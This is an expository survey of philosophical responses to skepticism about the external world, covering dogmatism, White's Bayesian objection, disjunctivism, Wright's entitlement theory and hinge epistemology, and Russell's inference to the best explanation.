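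A common objection is that some seemings have a bad origin. Peter Markie imagines two gold prospectors who look at the same nugget. It seems to be gold to the expert because of his training, and to the novice because he badly wants it to be. Phenomenal conservatism appears to imply that both have the same initial justification for believing it is gold. Dogmatists about perception face a similar problem. Pryor mentions evidence that people see an object as more orange if they believe it is a carrot, and replies that beliefs may affect experience in the way sunglasses do, without becoming part of what justifies anything. This shows that the belief about the object's color need not rest on the belief that it is a carrot, but not that an experience produced by a wish or a prejudice is just as good a reason as any other.

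### The objection from probability

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) argues that the fact that p looks true to a person does not justify her in believing p unless she has independent justification for rejecting the skeptical alternatives. One of his arguments uses only the probability calculus.

Suppose a woman is about to look behind a curtain. She is 0.5 confident that there is a hand behind it. She gives 0.1 to a deception, in which there is no hand but something, such as a wax model or a demon, makes it look to her exactly as if there is one. She gives the remaining 0.4 to neither. If there is a hand, the probability that she will have an experience as of a hand is 0.9, since the hand might be in shadow. If there is a deception, the probability is 1, and if there is neither, it is 0.

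She draws the curtain, and it looks to her as if there is a hand. The probability of this experience was 0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.4, or 0.55. By Bayes's rule, her confidence in the hand should rise from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. Her confidence in a deception should rise from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18, so her confidence that there is no deception should fall from 0.9 to about 0.82.

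Of a hundred curtains that match these figures, fifty hide hands, and forty-five of those hands look like hands. Another ten hide deceptions, all of which look like hands, and the other forty hide neither. Her experience rules out those forty and the five hands that don't look like hands, but none of these were deceptions. The chance that she is being deceived therefore rises from ten in a hundred to ten in fifty-five.

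The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The deception guarantees the experience, so the experience makes the deception more likely, unless she was already certain of having the experience or had ruled the deception out. If there is a hand, there is no deception, so she can never be more confident of the hand than she is that there is no deception. Her confidence in the hand after looking must therefore be lower than her confidence before looking that there would be no deception. With the other figures unchanged, she could reach 0.95 for the hand only if she began by giving the deception less than about 0.024. A skeptic who began with 0.1 for the hand and 0.5 for the deception would be only 0.15 confident of the hand after the same experience.

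McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, sets out how this counts against Pryor, using the example of a table that looks red but might be white and lit by red light. If a person is justified in believing that the table is red, and can tell that a red table is not a white one in red light, she is also justified in believing that the table is not a white one in red light. But the experience has made her less confident of this than she was, so she must have been justified in believing it before she looked. McBride says that one obvious reply for a dogmatist is to question the principle that justification carries over to obvious consequences, but he does not claim that this is the most promising reply, and he finds the principle very plausible.

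As Silins notes, the objection concerns only skeptical hypotheses that predict the experience. It applies to a hypothesis that would explain the experience without a cup or a hand, such as a detailed dream. The bare hypothesis that there is no external world does not imply that anyone will seem to see a hand, so these calculations do not show that the experience supports it.

### Three replies

Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* describes a reply by Pryor that changes the rules of probability. On the standard rules, someone who gives a deception a probability of 0.1 must give "no deception" 0.9, even if she knows nothing about the matter. Pryor allows her to leave some confidence uncommitted, so that her confidence in a claim and in its denial can add up to less than 1. She might give 0.1 to each, then raise her confidence in "no deception" when she sees the hand. This would remove the limit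 that her earlier confidence seemed to set.

This reply is partly right, since a person who knows nothing about a coin is in a different position from one who has tossed it a thousand times and seen five hundred heads. But an example from Wright makes the reply look less attractive. Suppose a man takes part in a trial of a drug that inverts colours. He knows that half the participants took the drug and half took a placebo, but not which he took. The wall looks red to him, but this no longer gives him a reason to believe that it is red. If evenly balanced information about his colour vision destroys his justification, it is puzzling that having no information should leave it intact. Pryor's rules can represent the difference between the two cases, but they do not explain why he would be better off with no information.

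Silins keeps the standard rules. He accepts that the experience makes "no deception" less likely, and so he thinks nobody can use Moore's hands to establish that she is not a handless brain in a vat. He also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that anyone whose experience justifies her in believing the hand is there has independent justification for rejecting the deception. But he thinks it doesn't follow that the first justification rests on the second. Whenever a person is justified in believing that she has hands, she is also justified in believing that all hands are hands, and nobody thinks her belief about her own hands rests on that. Perhaps her justification for believing in the hand and her justification for rejecting the deception both depend on her having no reason to suspect a deception.

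Moretti objects that the calculation shows more than that the two always occur together. The perceiver's confidence in the hand has to be lower than her earlier confidence that there is no deception, and the natural explanation is that the first depends on the second. However, a case Wright discusses suggests another explanation. A bag contains two red snooker balls, two balls of other colours and the white cue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and tells a friend only that it is red or white. The friend's confidence that it is red should rise from 0.4 to about 0.67, and her confidence that it is not the cue ball should fall from 0.8 to about 0.67. Yet her belief that it is red does not seem to rest on a separate belief that it is not the cue ball. Both beliefs rest on what she knows about the bag.

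So Silins may be right that the limit does not prove dependence on a belief about deception. But the friend relies on her knowledge of the bag as well as on what she hears. If the woman at the curtain is like the friend, she too relies on more than her experience, contrary to dogmatism. Silins's reply also leaves the skeptic's main question open, because he agrees that something other than the present experience has to justify people in rejecting a deception but leaves it to others to say what.

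Moretti's own reply is that White uses the wrong evidence. White's calculation uses the claim "it looks to me as if there is a hand", which a deception would make likely. For a dogmatist, the evidence is the experience itself, which presents a hand, and a deception is incompatible with there being a hand. The experience might therefore count against a deception even though the belief that one is having it counts in favour of a deception.

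But Moretti adds that if a person reflects on her experience and can work out how strongly it supports each hypothesis, what she is justified in believing then depends on the result. In his example, a man with his eyes shut knows that two of a room's four walls are red and two are white, and that a hidden red lamp shines on one of the white ones. He opens his eyes facing a wall chosen at random, and it looks red. Three of the four walls would look red and two of those are red, so his confidence that it is red should be two thirds. Moretti allows that the man may have justification for fully believing that the wall is red until he reflects. This is hard to accept, because he knew about the lamp before he opened his eyes, and it seems this knowledge should have affected his justification from the start.

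Moretti's distinction is more plausible for small children and animals, who may have reasons to believe things about the world without having any beliefs about their own experiences. It is little help to anyone who has begun to wonder whether she is dreaming. Moretti accepts this, except where she has no rational way to assign prior probabilities to skeptical hypotheses. Several philosophers think some hypotheses deserve higher priors because they explain more. If they are right, the dispute with the skeptic is about those priors and not about dogmatism.

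A prior probability need not be a premise. The woman at the curtain may never have thought about wax hands, and her 0.9 may just describe how ready she is to take things at face value. The objection shows that people must start with little confidence that they are being deceived if they are to end up confident that they are seeing hands, but not that they must start by believing a statement about their senses.

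### Once the question has come up

Wright describes a six-year-old, Sophie, who sees that her bedroom is untidy and that the cat is in its basket. Most people would say that she knows these things, though she could not discuss whether her eyes are reliable. The case looks like good evidence for dogmatism, but Wright suggests that Sophie may be excused from that question only because she cannot understand it, and that more is required of an adult who can.

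He imagines a man who says that he believes something because it looks that way to him and he has no reason to think his eyes are defective. Asked whether he thinks it reasonable to trust his eyes unless there is evidence against them, the man replies that he does not need a view about that. The man seems irresponsible, even if he has everything that dogmatism requires.

A dogmatist in his position could simply answer yes. She would then be accepting a claim about what it is reasonable to believe, not a claim that her eyes usually get things right. Pryor thinks experiences would justify beliefs however unreliable the experiences were, so the demon's victim could accept the same claim and be correct. This claim is a weaker starting point than the reliability premise, but it is also uncomfortable. As Wright points out, someone who says she is justified in believing the cup is there, but has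 no view about whether she is likely to be right, is close to contradicting herself.

Leite (2008), in *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism*, accepts that an experience can by itself be a good reason for a belief about the world, but places a condition on deliberate reasoning. Suppose a person sets aside all her beliefs about the world and asks whether she is a disembodied spirit deceived by a demon. She attends to her experience, concludes that she has hands, and infers for the first time that she is not such a spirit. Leite thinks she may not reason this way unless she already has a satisfactory belief that no demon is deceiving her.

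This explains why Moore's proof looks bad even to people who think experience justifies belief without help. It also avoids the easy knowledge that the ten-card test seemed to provide. But Leite acknowledges that if people who reason carefully need a belief about the demon after all, dogmatism is not enough to protect them from the standard skeptical arguments.

### Sellars's dilemma

Some philosophers doubt that an experience could be a reason for belief. Wilfrid Sellars attacked the "myth of the given" in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and others have drawn from his work a dilemma for the view that the regress of reasons ends in experiences, which support beliefs without needing support themselves. If an experience has no content, meaning that it does not present things as being one way rather than another, it can neither fit nor conflict with any belief, and it is hard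 to see how it could be a reason for one. If it does have content, such as that there is a cup on the table, it resembles a claim, and one can ask what reason there is to accept it.

Pain is a difficult case for the first part of this dilemma. A headache does not seem to present the world as being any particular way, but a person who has one needs nothing more to be justified in believing that she is in pain. That belief is only about the headache, though. For an experience to justify believing that there is a cup, it must be connected to cups in some way.

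Dogmatists therefore concentrate on the second part, and deny that everything with content needs justification. A hope for rain has content, but nobody asks for evidence that the hope is true. People ask for reasons for beliefs because a person can be reasonable or unreasonable in holding them. Moretti, following Pryor, says it makes no sense to ask whether an experience is justified in this way. But he thinks an experience can support a belief because, unlike a hope, it presents its content as how things actually are.

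This shows that a state could support beliefs without needing support itself. It is less clear whether presenting something as true is enough to be a reason. A newspaper headline also presents something as true, and readers need some reason to trust the newspaper. A dogmatist can answer that readers have other ways of finding out what happened, whereas nobody can step outside experience to check it. But that explains why people have to rely on experience, not why experience makes their beliefs likely to be true. In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Susanna Siegel challenges the claim that experiences cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. She argues that an experience can be irrational if fear or prejudice has shaped it, which would explain what is wrong with the wishful prospector.

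Sellars illustrated a further argument with a young man who sells ties. When his shop first gets electric light, he calls a tie green, but a customer takes him outside with it and they both see that it is blue. The young man learns to say that a tie only looks green in the shop. Sellars concluded that to understand what it is for something to look green, a person must already know a good deal about the conditions in which people can tell colours by looking.

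Pryor can agree, because he distinguishes between what a person needs in order to have a belief and what justifies it. Someone may need to know about lighting before she can think of a tie as green, but it does not follow that this knowledge is part of her reason for believing that the tie she sees is green. Sellars made a stronger claim, that a report of a colour has authority only if the speaker knows that such reports are reliable. Dogmatists deny this requirement, and the tie shop example does not establish it.

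### Seeing as a better reason

According to Pryor's dogmatism, someone who sees a cup and someone who hallucinates one have the same reason to believe a cup is there. Disjunctivists think this concedes too much. They hold that when it looks to someone as if there is a cup, either she is seeing one or it merely seems to her that she is, and that these two states need not have an experience in common. The name comes from "disjunction", the logical term for an either-or statement.

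Ali Hasan distinguishes two theories called disjunctivism. Metaphysical disjunctivism is about what experiences are. M. G. F. Martin, who defends it, holds that seeing a cup involves the cup itself, so no hallucination could be a mental event of the same basic kind. On his view, the most one can say about some hallucinations is that a person cannot tell them apart from seeing by reflection. Epistemological disjunctivism is about reasons, and is associated with John McDowell. He holds that a person who sees that there is a cup has that fact as a reason, while someone who hallucinates has a weaker reason, or none, even if she cannot tell the difference. Heather Logue also defends the idea that perception puts people in contact with things themselves, and she treats the two subjects together in *An Anti-Sceptical Metaphysics and Epistemology of Perception* (2026).

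Ordinary cases make the view attractive. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a girl playing hide-and-seek who spots her brother's foot behind the sofa. She knows where he is because his foot is in plain view, and it would be strange to say she would have had the same evidence even without a brother.

Disjunctivism also answers the objection from probability. If the evidence of the woman at the curtain is that she sees a hand, she could not have that evidence in a deception. Her confidence that there is no deception should therefore rise from 0.9 to 1, and nothing limits her confidence that there is a hand. The result depends entirely on what her evidence is.

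However, she may not be able to tell what it is. In the example of the hundred curtains, fifty-five people have an experience as of a hand, and all of them would say that they see one. Forty-five are right, and according to McDowell each of these has a reason that guarantees the truth of her belief. The other ten are wrong, and none of the fifty-five can find out which group she belongs to by looking harder. If they are all given the figures, the only sensible advice to each is to be about 82 per cent confident.

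A disjunctivist can fairly reply that the wax figures are a defeater, since someone who knows that many curtains hide wax hands has a special reason for caution that most people in kitchens lack. She can also say that a fallible capacity may still give a person knowledge when it succeeds, just as a good archer's hits are not accidental merely because she sometimes misses. Likewise, the existence of hallucinations does not show that a person who sees a cup has no better reason than someone who hallucinates one.

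This is a good defence of the claim that people who see have better reasons, but it does not help a person who wants to know whether she is one of them. Wright distinguishes having a warrant, roughly a justification, from being in a position to claim one. He complains that answering the skeptic by saying that our beliefs may in fact come from reliable faculties merely points to a welcome possibility. The same complaint applies here, because both the woman in the kitchen and the lifelong dreamer can say that if they see the cup, they have an excellent reason to believe it is there.

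Disjunctivism also has trouble with the woman's double, whom a demon has deceived all her life. If only seeing provides a good reason, the double seems to have almost none, although she has been just as careful. Silins rejects the view partly because it gives people too little justification when they are deceived. A disjunctivist could allow that the double's experience gives her some reason, though a weaker one than seeing would. But that weaker reason would have to come from how things seem to her, which raises the questions about dogmatism again.

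Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Dogmatism, Seemings, and Non-Deductive Inferential Justification*, raise a further objection to philosophers who explain perceptual knowledge by direct contact with things. Suppose that Fido has not bitten any of a thousand visitors, and his owner concludes that he will not bite the next one. She may be in direct contact with the dog, but hardly with the fact that his past behaviour makes a bite unlikely. Perhaps this only seems true to her. But it could seem just as true if the world had begun four seconds ago, so the skeptic can ask the same question about this seeming as about the cup. If the seeming is still a good enough reason for the owner's conclusion, it is not obvious why a seeming would not be good enough in the case of the cup.

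## Accepting an external world without evidence

A dogmatist thinks the woman in the kitchen can learn that there is a cup without first accepting anything about her senses. Other philosophers agree with the skeptic that the woman relies on an assumption without evidence, but deny that this makes her unreasonable. Of the replies to the skeptic, theirs comes closest to the idea that reasoning about the world starts from an axiom.

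### Hinges

Their main inspiration is *On Certainty*, a set of notes Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote shortly before his death in 1951. In them he responds to Moore, who claimed to know that he had hands and that the earth had existed for a long time. Wittgenstein agreed that such things are certain, but thought it was wrong to say "I know" about them, because people can only know things they could have been wrong about.

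He compared these certainties to hinges. A door can turn only because its hinges stay in place, and people can raise questions only because they exempt some propositions from doubt. A historian checks a story about Napoleon without checking whether every report of him is a forgery. A chemist may have many doubts about an experiment without doubting that the apparatus in front of her exists.

Wittgenstein argued that a doubt about one thing needs something else to stay fixed: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Lack of time to check everything is therefore not the only reason we leave some things unchecked. If the woman wonders whether this is the cup she mended last year, she can look for the crack, but only because she takes for granted that cracks in china do not heal.

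*In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology* (Coliva, 2020) describes the most widespread interpretation of Wittgenstein's notes. On this reading, hinges work like rules for weighing evidence, so they are neither justified nor unjustified, and neither known nor unknown. Some hinges change. For example, it was a hinge in 1950 that nobody had been to the moon, but it no longer is.

Wittgenstein's examples give good reason to think that every inquiry takes something for granted, but it does not follow that they all take the same thing for granted. Every door has a hinge, but no hinge is on every door. The assumptions in his examples can themselves be tested, since the woman can have her eyes examined and the chemist can find out whether someone has swapped her apparatus for a replica. We need a further argument to show that everything people believe through their senses depends on taking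 an external world for granted.

### Belief that nobody can help

David Hume had already suggested that nature gives people no choice about believing in bodies. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he wrote that we may ask what causes the belief, but "'tis in vain to ask, Whether there be body or not?" He thought that neither the senses nor reason could justify it. In *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), P. F. Strawson discussed Hume and Wittgenstein together. He called skeptical arguments idle because no argument will make anyone stop believing in bodies, and he thought arguments against the skeptic were equally idle because nobody believes in bodies because of them.

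If Hume and Strawson are right, it is pointless to tell people to give up their belief in an external world and unfair to blame them for keeping it. But a belief that someone cannot help may still be unreasonable, as when a man with a phobia believes that the lift will fall. Crispin Wright, in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, agrees that people do not choose what to trust, but says we can still ask whether someone who could choose would have good reason to trust the same things.

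Strawson would answer that people can question and justify things only within limits set by our natural commitments, so nobody can sensibly ask for a justification of those limits. This claim is much stronger than the claim that belief in an external world is unavoidable, and facts about human psychology alone cannot establish it.

### Wright's three steps

In his contribution to Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), Wright tries to say exactly how beliefs about the world depend on a hinge. He considers three propositions.

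1. My experience is in all respects as if I have a hand.
2. I have a hand.
3. There is a material world.

The experience in 1 is the best evidence anyone could have for 2, but it does not guarantee 2. According to the skeptic, it supports 2 only against a certain background, just as a red dot on a map is evidence of a hotel on the corner only if the map is of a real town. The background here includes 3. But it seems that we can get evidence for 3 only by inferring it from something like 2. So a person must be justified in believing 3 before she can be justified in believing 2, and vice versa. The skeptic concludes that she is justified in believing neither.

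Wright adds that the background has two parts, that there is a material world and that experience broadly represents it as it is. The first is stronger than the existence premise, because an external world might consist entirely of minds. The second is close to the reliability premise.

He calls a proposition a cornerstone for a region of thought if, without warrant (justification) for it, a person could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that region. One cornerstone for beliefs about hands and cups is that there is a material world. Another is that I am not now dreaming. If someone pinches herself to check whether she is dreaming, the pinch is evidence only if she really did it, which requires that she was not already dreaming.

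Wright grants the skeptic nearly all of this. But he points out that the arguments show only that nobody can get *evidence* for a cornerstone. The skeptic also needs to show that nobody has any warrant for it, and this doesn't follow if some warrants do not consist of evidence. Wright calls such a warrant an entitlement, a right to accept a proposition without any evidence, gathered or ungathered, that it is true. Graham and Pedersen (2020) explain in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* that Tyler Burge uses the word differently. Burge's entitlements apply to ordinary perceptual beliefs and come from the reliable working of the believer's senses, whereas Wright's apply to what those beliefs take for granted.

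Entitlement in Wright's sense also resembles a moral right in that people can have it without knowing that they do. Six-year-old Sophie can know that her bedroom is untidy without having accepted any proposition about matter. She becomes committed to the cornerstone only when she is old enough to claim that her beliefs are justified. So even on this view, people do not begin reasoning by accepting an external world.

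### What people may be entitled to

Wright needs some reason to think that entitlements exist, and he explores four.

He starts with Robinson Crusoe, who is starving on an island where the only food is a strange fruit. If the fruit is edible, eating it will save him. If it is not, he will die whether or not he eats it. Since eating may help and cannot leave him worse off, it is rational for him to act as if the fruit is edible, though he has no evidence that it is. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way. A similar argument can be made for perception. If the world is open to our senses, observation is the best way to find out about objects, and if it is not, nothing else we have will do better.

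Wright notices that this argument assumes there are objects to find out about. If there is a material world, the argument might entitle someone to accept the reliability premise, but it could not entitle her to accept that there is a material world. The argument also assumes that missing a truth is worse than believing a falsehood. According to *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure*, Nikolaj Pedersen has objected that someone who mainly wants to avoid error may do better to trust nothing.

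A different kind of entitlement comes from the nature of inquiry. Suppose someone counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. She takes it for granted that her eyes and memory were working, and that no book appeared or vanished as she counted. She could check these things, but each check would have its own presuppositions. Wright proposes that someone pursuing a worthwhile inquiry may trust one of its presuppositions if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if trying to justify it would only raise further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

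This is Wright's answer to the possibility that we are dreaming, since every investigation of the world presupposes that the investigator is awake. It does not cover a man who picks racehorses by rolling dice. He presupposes that his method works, but he could easily test it by more secure means, such as watching the races. Wright thinks it does not cover the existence of the material world either, because there the difficulty is that nobody has any idea how to begin checking, rather than that the checks would never end.

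He finds a third source of entitlement in the need to act. Nobody can avoid making decisions, and good decisions require that actions have regular effects, so people are entitled to trust that nature is regular. But they could deliberate well without supposing that things are made of matter.

That leaves what he calls entitlement of substance, which he only outlines. Perhaps anyone who takes her experience to be *of* something must suppose that things exist where she is not, and so must have some idea of what those things are. If so, she is entitled to some such idea.

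Wright himself says his theory is strongest for the claim that our senses are working and weakest for the claim that a material world exists.

### Accepting, believing and trusting

It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably believe something without evidence, and Wright concedes for the sake of argument that nobody can. He says cornerstones need a different attitude, which he calls acceptance. For example, a court must take it for granted that the accused is innocent, whatever its members privately believe, and a careful driver may act on the assumption that every other driver is a fool.

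But acting on an assumption is not enough. Suppose someone has only one tape measure and has come to doubt its accuracy. She can treat its readings as a working hypothesis, but she cannot reasonably *believe* that a table is two metres long while having no view about whether the tape is accurate. Likewise, the woman cannot reasonably believe that there is a cup while keeping an open mind about whether her eyes are reliable. So Wright concludes that the relevant kind of acceptance is trust, which excludes doubt but does not depend on evidence.

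Someone who trusts in this way that there is a material world thinks and acts much as a believer would. The two attitudes differ in what would make them reasonable. Wright says there is no harm in calling both beliefs, as long as we then ask whether every kind of belief needs evidence.

Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that this gives people only a practical reason to trust: Crusoe has an excellent reason to eat the fruit, but no reason to think it is edible. Wright replies that a practical reason can also be an epistemic one if the goal it serves is having true beliefs. He recognizes that this isn't enough, though. If a demon offered to teach powerful new methods of proof to anyone who believed Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers, believing it would lead to many truths, but something would still be wrong with the belief.

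Wright therefore adds that a real entitlement must not compromise any legitimate standard. He argues that "accept nothing without evidence" is not a legitimate standard, because one thing counts as evidence for another only against a background that people already accept. He compares regretting that inquiry rests on trust to regretting that not everyone can be at the front of the queue.

This is a good defence of people who trust against the charge of carelessness, but a weaker defence of what they trust. Suppose people in a remote village can set their clocks only by other clocks in the village. They do nothing wrong by trusting the church clock, but that does not make the clock more likely to be right. Coliva makes essentially this complaint, arguing that a genuinely epistemic warrant makes a proposition more likely to be true and that Wright's entitlements do not.

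### Leaching

If people merely trust that there is a material world, one may wonder how they can do more than trust that they have hands. Philosophers call this the leaching problem, and Wright compares it to rising damp, which starts in the foundations and gets into the walls. If a cornerstone is false, so is everything that depends on it, so the risk of accepting it without evidence seems to pass to the belief that one has a hand. But someone who *knows* that she has a hand is not supposed to be running that kind of risk.

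Wright originally replied that the risk does not pass to the belief about the hand. If there is a material world and the woman's eyes are working, she has excellent evidence that she has a hand, but she lacks evidence that both conditions hold. So she may know that she has a hand without knowing that she knows it.

Martin Davies raised the opposite problem, which he called alchemy. If the woman has evidence that she has a hand, she can infer that she is not a handless brain in a vat, and she then seems to have evidence for a cornerstone after all. Wright now accepts this, but says that the new evidence cannot make her more confident in the cornerstone than she was already entitled to be. He thinks this also deals with leaching, since cornerstones can have evidence in their favour. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* objects that hardly anyone except philosophers makes the inference,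 so this solution would protect only the few people who do.

The same paper traces leaching to the principle that a conclusion can be in no better standing than the premise it comes from, and argues that Wright should reject this principle. The principle seems to have exceptions. In a well-known example from Ted Warfield, a lecturer counts 53 people and concludes that her hundred handouts will be enough. There are really 52, but she still seems to know that she has enough. It isn't clear how far such cases help Wright, because the lecturer has good evidence that there are about fifty people, and nobody has comparable evidence for a cornerstone.

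### Leaching as a matter of probability

Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, give the problem a more exact form, using Roger White's argument against dogmatism. By that argument, the woman at the curtain must be less confident of the hand after looking than she was beforehand that there would be no deception. Put in terms of risk, this means that

P(no hand | experience) > P(deception)

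With the earlier figures, the risk that she is wrong about the hand is 0.18, and her risk in dismissing the deception is 0.1. So if the second risk is too high for her to be justified in dismissing the deception, the risk about the hand is too high as well. This threatens Wright's original reply, because the risk now affects her belief about the hand and not just her claim to know about it.

As before, the calculation applies only to detailed hypotheses that predict the experience, so it does not apply to step 3 of Wright's argument.

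Moretti and Wright suggest two ways out. The first is that a person entitled to a cornerstone is entitled to treat it as certain, though she need not feel certain. She then gives the deception a probability of zero, so no risk remains to pass on. But Bayes's rule never raises a probability of zero. If the words "You are a brain in a vat" scrolled across her visual field every morning for a year, she would have to remain certain that she was not one. Yet Wright's entitlements are supposed to lapse when people have sufficient reason to think the cornerstone false.

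The other way out, which Moretti and Wright find more promising, is to say that she is entitled to ignore the question. She then assigns no probability to being deceived or to not being deceived, so the calculation cannot begin. They imagine an epistemologist who has just given a talk on Descartes and cannot remember where she parked. She worries about her memory, but not that a demon has tampered with it. David Lewis held that nobody can properly ignore a possibility while attending to it. Moretti and Wright disagree, and quote Michael Williams's remark that to ignore someone at a party, he has to know that the person is there.

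This describes what sensible people do, and it lets the woman change her mind, since she can stop ignoring a possibility. But ignoring a possibility does not make it less likely. A jury may have to ignore a confession that the police obtained illegally, which gives the jurors a good reason to reach a verdict without it, but the confession still bears on whether the accused is guilty.

### Rules and commitments

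Coliva thinks Wright should not be looking for a warrant, because nobody has or needs any justification, with or without evidence, for believing that there is an external world. On her view, when a person has an experience of a hand, takes the external world for granted and has no defeaters, she is justified in believing that she has a hand. Coliva counts the assumption of an external world as part of rationality even though it is unjustified, just as the rule that bishops move diagonally is part of chess even though it is not itself a move.

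She therefore counts an assumption as rational if there is evidence for it, or if nobody can justify it but making it allows people to justify other things. A skeptic who recognises only the first condition has too narrow an idea of rationality. Coliva accepts the awkward consequence that the woman can know that she has a hand, and know that if she has a hand there is an external world, without knowing that there is an external world. Coliva thinks this is tolerable because it happens only with a few very general assumptions, which people rarely try to infer from anything.

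Pritchard hopes to avoid this consequence. As Coliva reports his view, people have "hinge commitments" rather than beliefs in hinges. These commitments are visceral, like an animal's confidence in the ground, and no reasoning produces them. The principle that people can extend their knowledge by deduction applies only to beliefs they reach by deduction, so it does not apply to hinges. The skeptic therefore cannot use it to argue that because people do not know there is an external world, they do not know they have hands. Pritchard combines this with disjunctivism, on which a person who sees her hand has a reason that guarantees it is there.

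Coliva doubts that this saves the principle, and thinks it shows only that the principle holds for some propositions and not others. Calling something a commitment probably doesn't put it beyond criticism either. Ohlhorst, in *Trust Responsibly* (2024), points out that we still call a fanatic's religious views beliefs even when no evidence could affect them. He thinks that a commitment to a hinge still involves endorsing something as true or accurate, and that even rules can be inaccurate. His example is that he played Monopoly by the wrong rules for most of his life. But Monopoly's rules can be checked against a rulebook, and it is harder to say what would make the rules of reasoning wrong.

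### Rival cornerstones

Wright asks what would stop people from being entitled to accept, without evidence, that wood spirits, ectoplasm or gods exist. The worry is more serious for hypotheses that philosophers have designed so that no evidence could count against them.

A man might take it as his cornerstone that his whole life is a dream, and devote himself to interpreting it. He has no sufficient reason to think this cornerstone is false, and any attempt to justify it would rest on presuppositions no more secure. He therefore seems to meet the conditions that were supposed to entitle the woman to trust that she is awake, and Crusoe's reasoning does not favour either of them.

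| | The world is material | Life is one long dream |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that the world is material | Mostly true beliefs about cups | Mostly false beliefs about cups |
| Trust that life is a dream | Mostly false beliefs about cups | Mostly true beliefs about cups |
| Trust neither | Few beliefs and few errors | Few beliefs and few errors |

No row is at least as good as the others in both columns.

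Wright could say that the dreamer doesn't need his cornerstone, because he can find his breakfast and predict what he will see next without it. But the woman doesn't need to assume that matter exists either. To make her predictions, she only needs to trust that her experiences will keep following the same patterns as before. Wright himself says it would take an argument to show that a solipsist could not live a manageable life.

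Idealism is a different kind of rival. An idealist may trust that an orderly reality exists beyond her own mind and that her senses are a good guide to it, and add that this reality is mental. Unlike the dreamer, she can still believe that there is a cup on the table, on the same evidence as everyone else. Wright's entitlement of substance would serve her as well as it would a materialist, since he says that it gives us only "a permission for matter and space". He makes a similar point about judgments of what is possible, which we may be entitled to trust without being entitled to David Lewis's theory that other possible worlds are as real as ours. By the same reasoning, people may be entitled to trust their eyes without being entitled to any theory of what they see.

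Coliva can reply to the dreamer that he has left the practice that determines what "rational" means, much as someone who moves his bishops sideways is no longer playing chess. But then calling him irrational only means that he follows a different practice, and he may ask why he should follow ours. The idealist is harder to exclude, because she forms the same beliefs about cups from the same experiences. She seems to share our practice and disagree only about what cups are made of.

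On Pritchard's view, we hardly face a choice here, because nobody picks a hinge commitment or can exchange it for another. This is a fair reply to someone who only pretends to take seriously the idea that everything around her is a dream. But if a person really grew up viscerally convinced of it, her commitment would have the same standing as ours.

Ohlhorst agrees that entitlement is arbitrary as it stands, and that almost anything could qualify in the right circumstances. He proposes that people are entitled only to the hinges they need to exercise intellectual virtues. Some of these virtues are fast and automatic, such as good eyesight, and others are slow and deliberate, such as care in weighing evidence. This rules out the crystal-ball gazer, if gazing is not a virtue. But good eyesight counts as one of the fast virtues because it is reliable, and it is reliable only if there is something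 for it to be right about. So the woman's entitlement to trust her eyes depends partly on whether the world is roughly as she trusts it to be. Ohlhorst accepts that entitlement depends on such facts. The dreamer, however, can say that if he is right, dream interpretation is the virtue and she has no entitlement.

Only a modest kind of trust survives these tests. Anyone who investigates anything has to trust that there is some order beyond what she is experiencing now, and that her experience is a guide to it. The woman, the idealist and even the dreamer can all share this trust, so it gives none of them an advantage. People therefore cannot justify preferring matter to a mind or a dream by claiming they are entitled to assume it, but they might justify it by showing that matter explains their experience better.

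## Inferring an external world from the order of experience

Bertrand Russell tried to show that real objects explain experience better than a dream does. In *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he starts from his own experiences, because he can doubt nearly everything else. He sees a cat in one part of the room and a little later in another. If the cat exists whether or not he is looking, it walked there. If it is only a set of colours and sounds in his experience, it stopped existing when he looked away and began to exist again somewhere else. The cat also gets hungry between meals. Russell finds it odd that its appetite should grow as fast while it does not exist as while it does, and he adds that a patch of colour cannot be hungry at all.

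Russell infers an external world from the order in his own experience, a kind of reasoning philosophers call inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Although it is natural to believe in a tablecloth that ten people at a dinner table all seem to see, he does not appeal to their agreement, because he knows about the other diners only by seeing and hearing them. Anyone who doubts the tablecloth should therefore doubt the diners too.

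He admits that the argument proves nothing. Life could be one long dream without any contradiction, and he claims only that this explains his experience less simply. He also says that nobody first comes to believe in an external world because of this argument, since people find the belief in themselves as soon as they begin to reflect. He thinks all knowledge has to start from such instinctive beliefs, and that we should give them up only when they clash with one another. If he is right about this, the example of the cat confirms something he could reasonably believe without it. Someone who starts from experience alone has to rely entirely on the argument from simplicity.

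### Hume's objection

Hume had already argued that no such inference could succeed. In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy* (1748), he says that whether external objects cause our perceptions is a question of fact, and he thinks only experience can settle such questions. People learn that fire causes smoke by finding the two together. To learn that cups cause experiences of cups, they would have to observe the cups as well as the experiences. But Hume thinks the mind is only ever aware of perceptions, so here experience "is, and must be entirely silent". He lists other possible causes of perceptions, such as the mind's own energy or an invisible spirit, and points out that dreams occur without the objects that appear in them.

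People seem to infer causes they have never observed. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, discusses an example that Hans Reichenbach gave in 1938, in which all of mankind lives inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Birds outside cast shadows on the ceiling, and mirrors throw a second set of their shadows on one wall. The people inside cannot see or hear the birds. But they could notice that a certain shadow on the ceiling always moves when a certain shadow on the wall does, and reasonably suspect that one thing outside causes both. Such inferences can go wrong. As Elliott Sober pointed out, the price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both been rising for centuries, presumably without a common cause.

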